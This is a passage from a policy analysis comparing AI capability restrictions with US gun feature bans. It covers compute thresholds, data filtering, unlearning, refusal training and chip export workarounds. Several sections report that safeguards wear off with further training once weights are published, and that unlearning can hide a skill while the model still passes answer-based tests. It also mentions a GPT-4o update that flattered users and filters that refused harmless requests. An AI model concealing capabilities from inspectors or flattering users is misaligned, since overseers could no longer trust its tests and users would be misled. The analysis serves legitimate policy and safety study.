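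A high score can also be misleading. The model may have seen the answers during training, and a practice network usually has no security staff who would notice an intruder and lock it out. Evaluators can make the test more realistic, at greater expense, or run trials comparing a group that attempts a task with the model's help to a group that attempts it without. For biological weapons, they have to substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones, and then argue about how much the results show about the real ones.

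Anthropic faced this uncertainty when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but could no longer clearly rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. That is a reasonable response to an ambiguous test when the consequence is a stricter filter, but a prosecutor could not use the same reasoning, because doubt about whether a defendant's model has a banned capability is normally a reason to acquit.

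### The reason not to look

If a legal duty begins when a developer discovers a dangerous capability, the developer has an incentive not to discover it. This is one reason Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on spending. Without cheating, the developer can run fewer attempts, give the model fewer tools or stop testing a little early, and each of these decisions will look like an ordinary way to save money.

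A criminal rule based on recklessness strengthens the incentive not to test. A developer whose own tests show that a model can automate AI research knows about the risk, and its records will prove that it knew. A developer that ran no tests may have been only negligent, and the criminal penalties in S. 5493 require at least recklessness, although deliberate ignorance is not always a defence.

Legislators can reduce the problem by making the tests compulsory and having outsiders run them. The trigger for testing then has to be something other than the capability, such as computation or research spending. Legislators can also regulate how much effort goes into the tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, asks developers to match the techniques that people misusing the model could realistically apply. Protecting developers from punishment for dangers they promptly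 report would also help, but it would be hard to reconcile with a rule that makes possessing the model a crime.

### A threshold as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that computation is a crude measure of danger, but want regulators to use it to select models for closer examination. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training a model, so a regulator can require tests in advance and use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. The EU's system broadly works this way, while California and New York use their thresholds to determine which developers must publish and report.

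This reply is persuasive when the threshold is used as a filter, because the mistakes are fairly minor. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some testing and paperwork. The rules don't cover a dangerous model below the line, but it would have been unregulated without the law too, and a power of designation may still bring it under the rules. Mistakes are more serious when the same threshold is used for a prohibition. Under S. 5493, a developer of a harmless model above 10^25 operations would have to stop work until the new department was ready, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025.

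A filter also needs adjusting as methods improve. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computation threshold starting in 2027, and the EU's AI Act gives the Commission a similar power. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology only recommends changes, each year beginning in 2027, and the legislature decides. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, starts at 10^26 operations but would let the Secretary of Energy write a different definition if Congress approved it, according to Congress Docket, a website that tracks bills. The bill's testing programme would also help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence or escape human control, according to the copy on Congress.wiki, and the Secretary would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent framework.

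An agency can update a numerical threshold much faster than a legislature can, but that power is easier to justify for a reporting duty than for a crime. Lowering a reporting threshold means more paperwork for developers, whereas redefining a forbidden capability could expose people to prison for keeping a model that had been legal to own. Owners of bump stocks faced that risk when the federal firearms bureau reversed its position that the devices were legal.

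## How makers and owners got around weapon feature bans

AI developers have had little time to respond to capability rules, but gun makers have been responding to feature bans since 1989. Most of their responses were legal. They redesigned banned guns, raised production before a ban took effect, and sold other guns that served much the same purpose. Owners kept the guns and magazines they already had, and some people now make guns at home.

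### Redesigned guns

After the 1994 federal ban, Colt sold lawful versions of its AR-15, such as the Sporter and Match Target models. The ban also covered Intratec's TEC-9 pistol, the assault weapon most common in crime. Intratec then brought out the AB-10, short for "after ban". Koper and colleagues report that the AB-10 lacked the TEC-9's threaded barrel and barrel shroud but was otherwise identical. It accepted the TEC-9's 32-round magazines.

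The Violence Policy Center's *New Study Reveals More Than 40 Gunmakers Currently Marketing Assault Weapons* (2004), a press release from a group that advocates stricter gun laws, counted more than 40 such makers across 22 states. It also estimated that American companies had produced more than a million "post-ban" assault weapons since 1994. These guns met the group's definition of an assault weapon but not the law's, so the estimate reflects how far the two definitions differed.

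Redesign worked much better for rifles than for pistols, as the production figures that Koper and colleagues collected show:

| Change in US production | 1990–91 to 1993–94 | 1993–94 to 1996–97 | 1996–97 to 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles, then their legal versions | +81% | −51% | +156% |
| All rifles | +22% | +8% | +18% |
| Assault pistols, then their legal versions | +69% | −80% | −35% |
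| All handguns | +47% | −47% | −10% |

The assault rifle figures are approximate because they include every rifle that the makers of AR-15 types produced. By these figures, the companies were making about a quarter more rifles by 1999–2000 than at the peak before the ban. Koper and colleagues suggest that most rifle buyers wanted a gun for hunting or other sports and could do without the military features. Buyers of assault pistols seem to have been harder to satisfy, and Intratec went out of business after 1999. Demand for all handguns was falling along with crime, so the ban explains only part of the drop. Still, a feature seems able to matter to buyers even when it has little effect on how a gun fires.

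Congress never closed this gap. A 2003 bill modelled on California's stricter law did not pass, and the federal ban expired in 2004. The Violence Policy Center had warned that simply renewing the ban would leave every gun in its study on the market.

### Buying and building ahead of the ban

The Senate first voted for the federal assault weapons ban in November 1993, ten months before it took effect. Every gun finished before the deadline was exempt, so manufacturers increased production, which peaked in 1994, and buyers bought ahead of the ban. Assault rifle prices rose 16% from 1993 to 1994 and another 13% in 1995. By 1996 they had returned to their earlier level, probably because the extra production had met speculators' demand.

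The debate in Congress therefore enlarged the stock of guns that the law was supposed to shrink. That mattered because researchers expected the ban to work by making the guns scarce, which would raise prices beyond the reach of criminals, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Rifle prices stayed high for about two years. Assault pistols fit the theory a little better. Their average price hardly changed during the 1990s, but the cheap handguns that Koper and colleagues compared them with fell 13% in price between 1994 and 1999, so assault pistols became relatively more expensive.

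Koper and colleagues expected any serious discussion of a wider ban to raise prices and production again. Advance notice of state bans has the same effect on a smaller scale. In *California* (2016), the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA) reminded members that 21 December was the last day to start the purchase of rifles that a new state law would soon reclassify.

### Old magazines and the guns that took them

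The federal limit of 10 rounds applied only to magazines made after the ban began. Gun industry sources estimated that 25 million larger magazines were available in the United States in 1995. Importers brought in another 4.7 million from 1995 to 2000, including about 3.7 million in 1999. Importers had to certify that the magazines were made before the ban, but American officials could hardly check this with foreign manufacturers. By the end of 2000, the government had approved 47.2 million for import, although importers may have sought approval for more than they could obtain.

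Large handgun magazines cost nearly 80% more in 1998 than in 1993, whereas prices for rifle magazines had fallen back to roughly their pre-ban level. But a magazine is a small part of the cost of a gun. Before the ban, a TEC-9 typically sold for $260, and distributors advertised a large magazine for it at about $16.50. Even if the magazine's price had doubled, few people who could afford the pistol would have gone without a large magazine.

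These magazines also fit many ordinary pistols that the ban did not cover. Someone who could no longer buy a new TEC-9 could buy one of these pistols and an old magazine. In the four cities where Koper and colleagues could track large magazines, criminals' use of other guns with them held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s, which offset the decline in their use of assault weapons.

Koper and colleagues thought the government might have to restrict foreign magazines for the ban to work as intended, but imports of old magazines remained legal until the ban expired. The exemption for old magazines was the weakness here, since manufacturers had found no way to make a new 30-round magazine count as a 10-round one.

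### The import rule that officials rewrote

Foreign rifles also had to comply with the Gun Control Act of 1968, which allows imports only of types of gun generally considered particularly suitable for sport or easy to adapt to it. In 1989, ATF identified eight military features and refused to admit semi-automatic rifles with any of them except the ability to accept a detachable magazine, which some sporting rifles also have. Foreign makers removed the other seven features, and ATF approved the modified rifles.

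Imports of rifles that could take large military magazines increased tenfold, from about 19,000 in 1991 to 191,000 in 1993. They fell to about 21,000 in 1994, mainly because of an embargo on guns from China.

In November 1997, President Clinton and the Treasury Secretary ordered a review, suspended existing permits for nearly 600,000 rifles, and put off decisions on applications for another million. This prevented the kind of rush that had preceded the 1994 ban. The review covered at least 59 models, and all but one could accept a large magazine designed for a military rifle. ATF found no sporting use for that ability and in April 1998 made it a disqualifying feature, which excluded those models.

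The bureau also decided to apply its findings to the whole type, so an importer could no longer exempt one model by showing that some people used it for target shooting. *Target America* (1998), a study published a month before the decision, examined the bureau's earlier practice of judging imports gun by gun.

Officials could act without a new statute because Congress had written a purpose into the 1968 Act and left the details to the Treasury. The Senate's report on the Act explained that it was difficult to define the characteristics of dangerous weapons without also excluding good sporting guns. In *Gun South v. Brady* (1989), a federal appeals court upheld an earlier suspension of import permits. The importer argued that its rifle had not changed physically since the bureau approved it, but the court replied that this put too much weight on the rifle's structure, because the bureau also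 had to consider how people used it.

The 1998 decision stopped these imports, but its wider effect is less certain. American production of legal AR-15 types recovered soon afterwards, and Koper and colleagues think some of the demand may have shifted to those rifles. According to the Congressional Research Service, some domestic companies were already building rifles mostly from imported parts. Officials can also enforce a discretionary test less strictly over time. *Issue new criteria to enforce the “sporting purposes” requirement* (2020), a paper from the gun control group Giffords, quotes three senators who complained in 2011 that the government had not enforced the test aggressively since the Clinton years.

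### California's changing definition of a fixed magazine

California tightened its own ban in 1999 to cover the redesigned rifles. A semi-automatic rifle with even one listed feature now counted as an assault weapon, but still only if it could accept a detachable magazine. From 2007, according to the gun magazine Recoil, owners used a device called a bullet button, which let them remove the magazine only with a tool. The law treated such a magazine as fixed, so the rifle could keep its pistol grip and other listed features.

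The legislature responded in 2016 with two bills, SB 880 and AB 1135. The California Assembly Committee on Public Safety (2016) said SB 880 was meant to close "the bullet button loophole". Under the new definition, a magazine is fixed only if nobody can remove it without disassembling the firearm's action, the part that loads and fires each round. Owners could keep rifles with bullet buttons if they registered them with the state.

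Manufacturers responded to the bullet button ban in less than a week. *'New' bullet button is compliant with fresh ban on 'old' bullet buttons* (2016), published on 6 July, describes one replacement that worked only when the owner had partly disassembled the rifle. Another company was advertising a product it had first sold in 2014 to comply with a New York law.

These replacements came closer to what California wanted than the bullet button had, because opening the action is more trouble than pressing a button with a tool. But the definition specifies a step the owner must take without setting a minimum reloading time, so a quicker way to do that step could weaken the rule again.

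Owners could also choose a "featureless" rifle, which has a detachable magazine but none of the listed parts. The 2016 bills did not cover these rifles, and the enthusiasts' site Pew Pew Tactical told readers they did not need to register them. A featureless rifle fires the same ammunition as one with the listed parts, and its owner can change magazines just as quickly. Over seventeen years, California had improved its definition and tied one part of it much more closely to the danger, but owners could still comply by avoiding the listed parts.

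### Pistols that owners can convert

In other cases, a manufacturer sells a lawful gun and somebody else converts it into a machine gun. Federal law already forbids the conversion. California's AB 1127, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, bars dealers from selling certain semi-automatic pistols that are easy to convert. According to En Bloc Press' *Sunsets and Switches*, the law defines these pistols by the design of an internal trigger part, and the definition covers Glock pistols and others built on the same pattern.

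AB 1127 pressures the manufacturer to change the gun instead of relying on police to catch each person who converts one. The Office of Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel's *Governor Newsom Signs First-In-The-Nation Legislation to Close DIY Machine Gun Loophole* (2025) calls the ease of conversion "a deadly design flaw". A redesign that made conversion much harder would be a success for this law.

Opponents think the definition is too broad. A Republican analysis quoted by The Washington Times (2025) argues that nearly any semi-automatic pistol could in theory be converted. It also says that newer Glocks are designed to resist the usual conversion devices, but that California's separate list of approved handguns already kept them out of shops. If so, the list was preventing people from buying the safer design that another state rule was meant to encourage.

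The sales ban took effect on 1 July 2026, with exemptions for private transfers through a dealer and some existing stock. By then New York, Connecticut and Maryland had passed similar laws, and the gun groups that sued over California's law had dropped their case, according to the Office of Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel (2026). That lawsuit produced no ruling on whether the definition is lawful. The ban is too recent to show how manufacturers will respond.

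### Guns made at home

People who make guns at home don't need a manufacturer to redesign anything. According to PBS, the number of privately made guns that police recovered in crimes and reported to the federal government rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. The figures don't separate guns made on 3D printers from those assembled from kits.

Governments first tried to regulate the kits and parts. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some kits as firearms. California also has its own restrictions. According to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026), police recovered 37% fewer of these untraceable guns in 2025 than in 2021. Crime with all kinds of guns also fell in that period, so the rules may explain only part of the drop.

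Legislators now want 3D printers to block gun parts, and New York enacted the first law requiring this in May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), software would compare every design with a library of gun parts and reject any that are similar. A panel of experts will write the standards, and printers will not need the software until 2029, or later if the panel decides that it is not yet feasible.

California followed in September with AB 2047, but only after legislators had weakened it. A June version would have made manufacturers declare that each model had blocking technology, and the state would have published a list of the printers that dealers could sell. Another version would have made it a crime to disable the technology with intent to make guns. The final text, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes industrial standards:

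- From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology.
- If it has, the department has 24 months to issue guidance or regulations, with minimum performance standards for printers on sale in California.
- If no standard exists by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* reports that ASTM had no such standard when legislators amended the bill, and expects that the ban will never start without one. Existing printers are exempt in any case, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*.

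NRA-ILA's *California* (2026) cites printing professionals who say technology to block gun designs on 3D printers does not exist and nobody can build it. The second claim is too strong, because software can recognise an exact copy of a known file. It is much harder to recognise an altered design without also rejecting ordinary brackets and tubes, because printers make all kinds of parts and a part's shape often doesn't reveal what it is for.

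The courts have not settled whether a state may restrict the designs themselves. The Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* notes that VanDerStok concerned physical kits and did not decide whether design code is protected speech.

### Compliance or evasion

People disagree about whether these design changes were evasion or compliance. The Violence Policy Center said in a September 2004 statement that the industry had "made a mockery" of the federal ban. NRA-PVF, the National Rifle Association's political committee, wrote that California's magazine locks "were built to comply" with the law at the time. The Congressional Research Service wrote that manufacturers had changed their designs to evade the ban or to comply with it, depending on one's point of view.

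Removing features to meet the 1994 ban is better described as complying with it than as getting around it. Congress knew the ban was narrow. An earlier draft would have let ATF ban any weapon that "embodies the same configuration" as a listed gun, and the House report on the final bill presented the specific list of characteristics as an improvement. A company that removed a bayonet mount produced a rifle that Congress had deliberately left legal, even if many supporters of the ban disliked the result.

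The bullet button is a better example of evasion. California's test made an exception for fixed magazines, which made sense only if they were slow to replace. A magazine held in by a bullet button counted as fixed but could be replaced quickly, which removed much of the reason for the exception. Even Recoil, a publication sympathetic to gun owners, wrote that they had been using a "loophole". But they still obeyed the law as written, and it would have been unfair to prosecute them for defeating a purpose that the legislature had failed to state.

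In practice, a legislator has to ask whether the easiest way to comply with a ban also reduces the danger. Removing a flash suppressor doesn't, but making a smaller magazine does.

### Which limits were hardest to design around

Lists of outward features were the easiest to design around, because a manufacturer could remove a part and sell nearly the same gun. California's definition of a fixed magazine held up better after 2016, when the state defined it as a magazine that an owner cannot remove without taking the gun apart.

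The limit on magazine capacity was the hardest for manufacturers to design around, but it failed to make large magazines scarce because millions of old ones remained legal and importers could add to the supply. Such a limit can have an effect within a few years only if it exempts little or none of the existing stock.

The 1998 import decision was the most successful response to a redesign. ATF could update its criteria without waiting for Congress, it chose a criterion closely related to the danger, and the suspension of permits kept importers from stocking up in the meantime. This flexibility hurt importers, because rifles that ATF had approved could no longer be imported, even though neither the statute nor the rifles had changed.

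## Can an AI capability be withheld, and what do makers and users do next?

An AI model has no separate part for each skill, so withholding a skill is harder than leaving a bayonet mount off a gun. Developers have five main ways to do it.

| Method | What the developer does | If the weights are published |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Leaves dangerous material out of the training data | Lasts longest, because the model never learned the material |
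| Knowledge removal, or "unlearning" | Alters a trained model so that it stops using certain knowledge | Usually wears off with modest further training |
| Refusal training | Teaches a trained model to decline harmful requests | Also wears off with further training |
| Filters on requests and answers | Runs separate software that blocks dangerous exchanges | Users can run the model without it |
| Vetted access | Gives the full model only to approved customers | Ends, because anyone can have the model |

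Determined people can defeat all of these safeguards, so developers usually combine several.

### Leaving material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They listed key terms from scientific papers on risky biology, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. About 8% of the documents did. In the strictest version, they removed all of these documents. In another, they used a small AI model to check some of them and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

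The researchers tested the models on biology questions related to weapons but harmless in themselves. In the harder of two formats, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge or common sense. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best safeguards added after their original training.

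These were small models, and the test covered facts rather than laboratory skill. The filtered models also answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model connected to a search engine might be able to look up much of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the passage may not need the model.

Anthropic's results were more modest. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in programming, prose or general knowledge. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Such filtering would satisfy a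 law requiring developers to filter their data, but perhaps not a law forbidding the capability.

Filters can remove individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used this method to try to remove medicine while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for separating weapons knowledge from ordinary science. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The word-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams, slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, and no worse on other subjects. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, though Rathi and Radford warn that much larger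 ones might learn from the few examples a filter misses.

The main drawback of filters is that they discard useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents it was looking for, but that only 44% of those it flagged belonged to that group and the rest were harmless. Their own method keeps the text but directs what the model learns from it into a small set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. On a small model (254 million parameters) trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to neighbouring subjects than filtering did, but general training took 6% more computation.

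Data filtering can also fail. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found it ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They suspect that implementation details matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how.

### Why some skills are easier to leave out

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) concludes from early evidence that filtering seems to work better against complex harmful skills, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Casper and colleagues likewise find that filtering out a whole scientific or engineering field has lasting effects, but filtering out toxic language or a niche scientific topic does not.

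O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the explanation is that precise technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents, and a model that has never seen them cannot easily work it out. Rudeness needs no special knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any large body of text. Some models trained without toxic text were more vulnerable to certain attacks, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the experiments so far.

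If filtering works best against dangers that depend on precise knowledge, it suits people who would restrict only a few catastrophic capabilities, because biological and chemical weapons require such knowledge. Developers don't always filter for those dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering for personal data and adult content, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future.

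### Removing knowledge after training

Developers have to filter the data before training, and few want to pay to train a model again after discovering that it has a dangerous skill. Removing the knowledge from the trained model would be much cheaper if it worked.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues showed why adjusting a trained model to suppress a capability usually doesn't remove it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then adjusted the bilingual model until its answers matched the English-only model's almost exactly and it appeared to know no Korean. But when they gave both models some Korean text to learn from, the formerly bilingual model picked up the language much faster, because the adjustment had hidden its Korean without removing it.

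The researchers remedied this with distillation, training a new model only on the adjusted model's answers. The new model behaved the same way as the adjusted one, and relearned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never seen any. A variant that needs less computation damages the old model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. At its strongest, this was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the computation. That would still be expensive for a frontier developer, and nobody knows whether the result holds for models thousands of times larger.

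In the Korean experiment, an inspector who saw only the models' answers could not have told which one still had the skill. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that nobody can yet certify that a method has removed knowledge rather than concealed it. A company ordered to remove a capability could therefore pass every test of its model's answers without having complied. Concealment may be good enough if the company keeps the weights private, but not if it publishes them.

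*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", points out that a model equivalent to one never trained on certain material must also lose any useful abilities that came from that material. A method that keeps those abilities may be valuable, but it has not fully removed the material's influence.

### Refusals, filters and vetted customers

The other methods leave the knowledge in the model and control who can get it out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's version. They would like to remove dangerous capabilities entirely, but say removal has "remained elusive technically" and might damage beneficial uses too much. They rely instead on refusal training, on monitoring, and on restricting the riskiest models to approved users.

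Refusals and filters block some answers to honest users. Anthropic's filter for nuclear weapons content, once in use, flagged some harmless conversations about current events. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together identified the mistake. The filter also caught requests from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. In early 2025 the company reported that a filter for weapons content had increased the computation needed to run the model by about 24% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A service that handles a million requests a day would refuse 3,800 more of them at that rate.

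Vetting customers avoids many of these mistakes, because the developer can consider who is asking as well as what they ask. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and approved users a complete one, which the developer could make by training the filtered model on the missing material instead of starting again. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping the dangerous documents in a separate library that a filtered model could search only for trusted users. Either arrangement would suit a virologist at a university, but it would be less fair to a student, or to a researcher in a country where the developer cannot check credentials.

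A developer can withdraw a capability after release only if it has kept the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI could not have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers set stricter limits before publishing weights than before selling access. Their employers include Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models. The researchers add that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

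### Coding and cyber security

Cyber security is the hardest case because a hospital's security tester and a criminal may ask a model to look for the same flaw in the same program.

Experiments on removing capabilities appear to conflict. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* found that existing methods left models "practically unusable for code generation". *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this kind of damage to the vocabulary and reasoning steps that harmful and harmless technical tasks share, which cause changes meant for one to spread to the other. Yet *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a method that greatly reduced scores on offensive-security questions with minimal effect on general computing knowledge. *UNBIND* (2026) describes another that cut a model's reproduction of selected code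 by 97.3–99.1%, while the model solved at most two fewer problems on one programming test and at most six fewer on another.

The two successes are narrow. *UNBIND* stops a model from repeating particular programs it has memorised, which helps with copyright but doesn't stop the model from writing a new program that does the same thing. It also works while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged, so it would not protect a model that other people can download. The other method made a model worse at answering questions about hacking, but such a model may still be able to find a flaw by reading the code, as a good programmer can without having studied security.

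Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether data filtering could separate offensive from defensive skill. The obvious approach, removing everything about software flaws, would make the model write less secure programs and be of little help to the people who fix those flaws. Bengio and colleagues also point to a commercial obstacle, since strong coding ability is among the things customers value most.

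Filters and vetted access are better suited to preventing cyberattacks, because they can take account of the user's identity, permission and pattern of requests. But these safeguards end when the weights are published. For biological weapons, a developer can use a method that still works after publication, but that method cannot yet separate harmful from legitimate uses of hacking skills. A law against releasing models with dangerous hacking skills would therefore come close to a ban on publishing the weights of the best coding models.

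### Chips designed to fall below the line

Makers of AI chips have already responded to a capability rule much as gun makers did. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that reached set speeds both in calculating and in exchanging data with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, the speed at which the restriction began. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed in 2023.

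In October 2023, the department replaced its test of data exchange with limits on calculating speed, both in total and relative to chip size. The *Financial Times* had reported in August that Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. Chips already delivered stayed in use, like the old magazines that Congress exempted in 1994. Nvidia next designed the H20, with about 15% of the H100's calculating speed but faster memory. Training depends heavily on calculating speed, but the H20 was good for running finished models, which often depends more on memory.

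Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the line, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, this time citing its memory and data-exchange speeds. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200.

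The second rule worked better than the first, because the H20 lacked most of the chip's value for training, whereas the H800 lacked little that mattered for many kinds of work. But each rule limited only some of the features that make a chip useful, and Nvidia improved the others. The changes in 2025 came instead from the government changing its mind about whether China should have the chips at all.

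DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips built to comply with an American rule. It published the model's weights in December 2024, so anybody can download them.

### Smaller training runs and other suppliers

A developer can treat a compute threshold in the same way. If it planned a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations, it could use 10% less data and finish at 9.45 × 10^25, below California's threshold, and the model would be only slightly worse. It is hard to know whether anyone has done this, because developers rarely publish their totals and may train with less just to save money. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual approximation, a third of the European threshold, but nothing suggests that European law influenced its size. Many runs ending just below a threshold would be better evidence of avoidance than any single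 small model.

Customers can respond to a restriction by changing supplier. When OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it would block access to its programming interface from China, Zhipu (now Z.AI), Baidu and Alibaba within days offered OpenAI's customers free usage or help with moving. Zhipu and Alibaba have since published the weights of some of their strongest models, which American companies use too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he found good, fast and cheap. Airbnb was not escaping a restriction, but its choice shows that a customer who wants to escape one faces few obstacles.

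Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, so withholding a capability from closed models may only delay its spread. It can also make misuse harder to detect. A company that refuses a suspicious request still has a record of it and can close the account or call the police. If the customer then switches to a model on their own computer, nobody else has a record of what they ask it. This is a reason to monitor ambiguous requests rather than refuse them outright, but it hardly applies to requests for help with a pathogen.

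### The models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The directive applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

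Formally, this restriction applied only to certain users, and Americans could have kept the models. The company withdrew them from everyone because it had no quick way to separate its customers by nationality. If a rule depends on vetting users, the vetting has to be in place first, or the rule will cut off legitimate users, such as a hospital's security tester, along with attackers.

The reasons for the ban are less clear than its effects. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns, and Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department lifted it after reviewing national security concerns. But Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, writes that the government never explained the ban.

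OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order in June had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. That label seems fair, because a competitor had just lost two models when the government asked OpenAI to hold one back. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported.

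These events show that the government can have a model withdrawn worldwide very quickly, as long as one company holds the weights. The withdrawal also took the models away from customers who used them to find and repair flaws. The events do not show whether the withdrawal prevented any harm.

Even a complete record of attacks during those weeks might not show whether the ban prevented any. If the two models would have contributed to an average of one serious attack a year without the ban, the chance of none in any given 19 days would be about 95%. At ten attacks a year, it would be about 59%. A June without serious attacks is therefore weak evidence that the ban worked, and equally weak evidence that it was unnecessary. Attackers could also have used other models or waited until July. To estimate the ban's effect, researchers would need to know what the government feared, how many suspicious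 users Anthropic had been seeing, and where those users went when the models became unavailable.

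## Did weapon feature bans reduce harm?

After three decades of study, researchers still disagree about whether the 1994 assault weapons ban saved lives. Criminals used the banned guns less after 1994, but nobody has shown that the ban reduced overall gun violence. There is some evidence that limits on magazine size reduce the number of people shot in mass shootings, but the evidence for banning assault weapons themselves is weaker.

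### Why the effect is hard to measure

Mass shootings, which prompt many of these laws, are rare. *Firearm Type and Number of People Killed* (Barnard, Wright-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) attributes less than 1% of American firearm deaths to them. *Policy Solutions to Address Mass Shootings* (Rocque, Duwe and colleagues, 2021) counts 165 mass public shootings from 1976 to 2020, or fewer than four a year.

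Suppose a law prevented five of the 40 such shootings a country would otherwise have had in a decade. Chance alone commonly moves a total of 40 by about six in either direction, so researchers could easily miss the law's effect, or see an effect where there was none. RAND, a research organisation, has reviewed the evidence on American gun laws since 2016. *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (RAND, 2022) warns that a study that finds no statistically significant effect was usually too weak to detect one.

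Ordinary gun crime provides many more cases to study, but it was already falling. Gun homicides fell by 38% between 1994 and 1999, from about 16,300 to 10,100. Experts attribute the decline to changing drug markets, a strong economy, better policing and higher imprisonment, among other causes. Simply comparing gun crime before and after the ban would credit the ban with the effects of all these causes.

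The law's design also made its effects hard to measure. It exempted existing guns and magazines, so any benefit would have appeared gradually, with no clear date to look for it. Congress also restricted assault weapons and large magazines on the same day, so researchers cannot tell from national figures which restriction caused any change.

### What happened to the banned guns

To deal with these problems, Koper, Woods and Roth asked first whether the banned items became scarcer, then whether criminals used them less, and only then whether fewer people were shot. A fall in shootings would be poor evidence that the ban worked if criminals were using as many of the banned items as before. The same order would suit a study of an AI restriction, since a drop in cyberattacks would be weak evidence that the restriction worked if attackers could still get the forbidden capability.

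Koper and colleagues report that assault weapons made up about 2% of crime guns in most studies and no more than 8% in any. Most of these assault weapons were pistols. Their share was somewhat higher in murders of police officers and in mass murders, with estimates as high as 13%.

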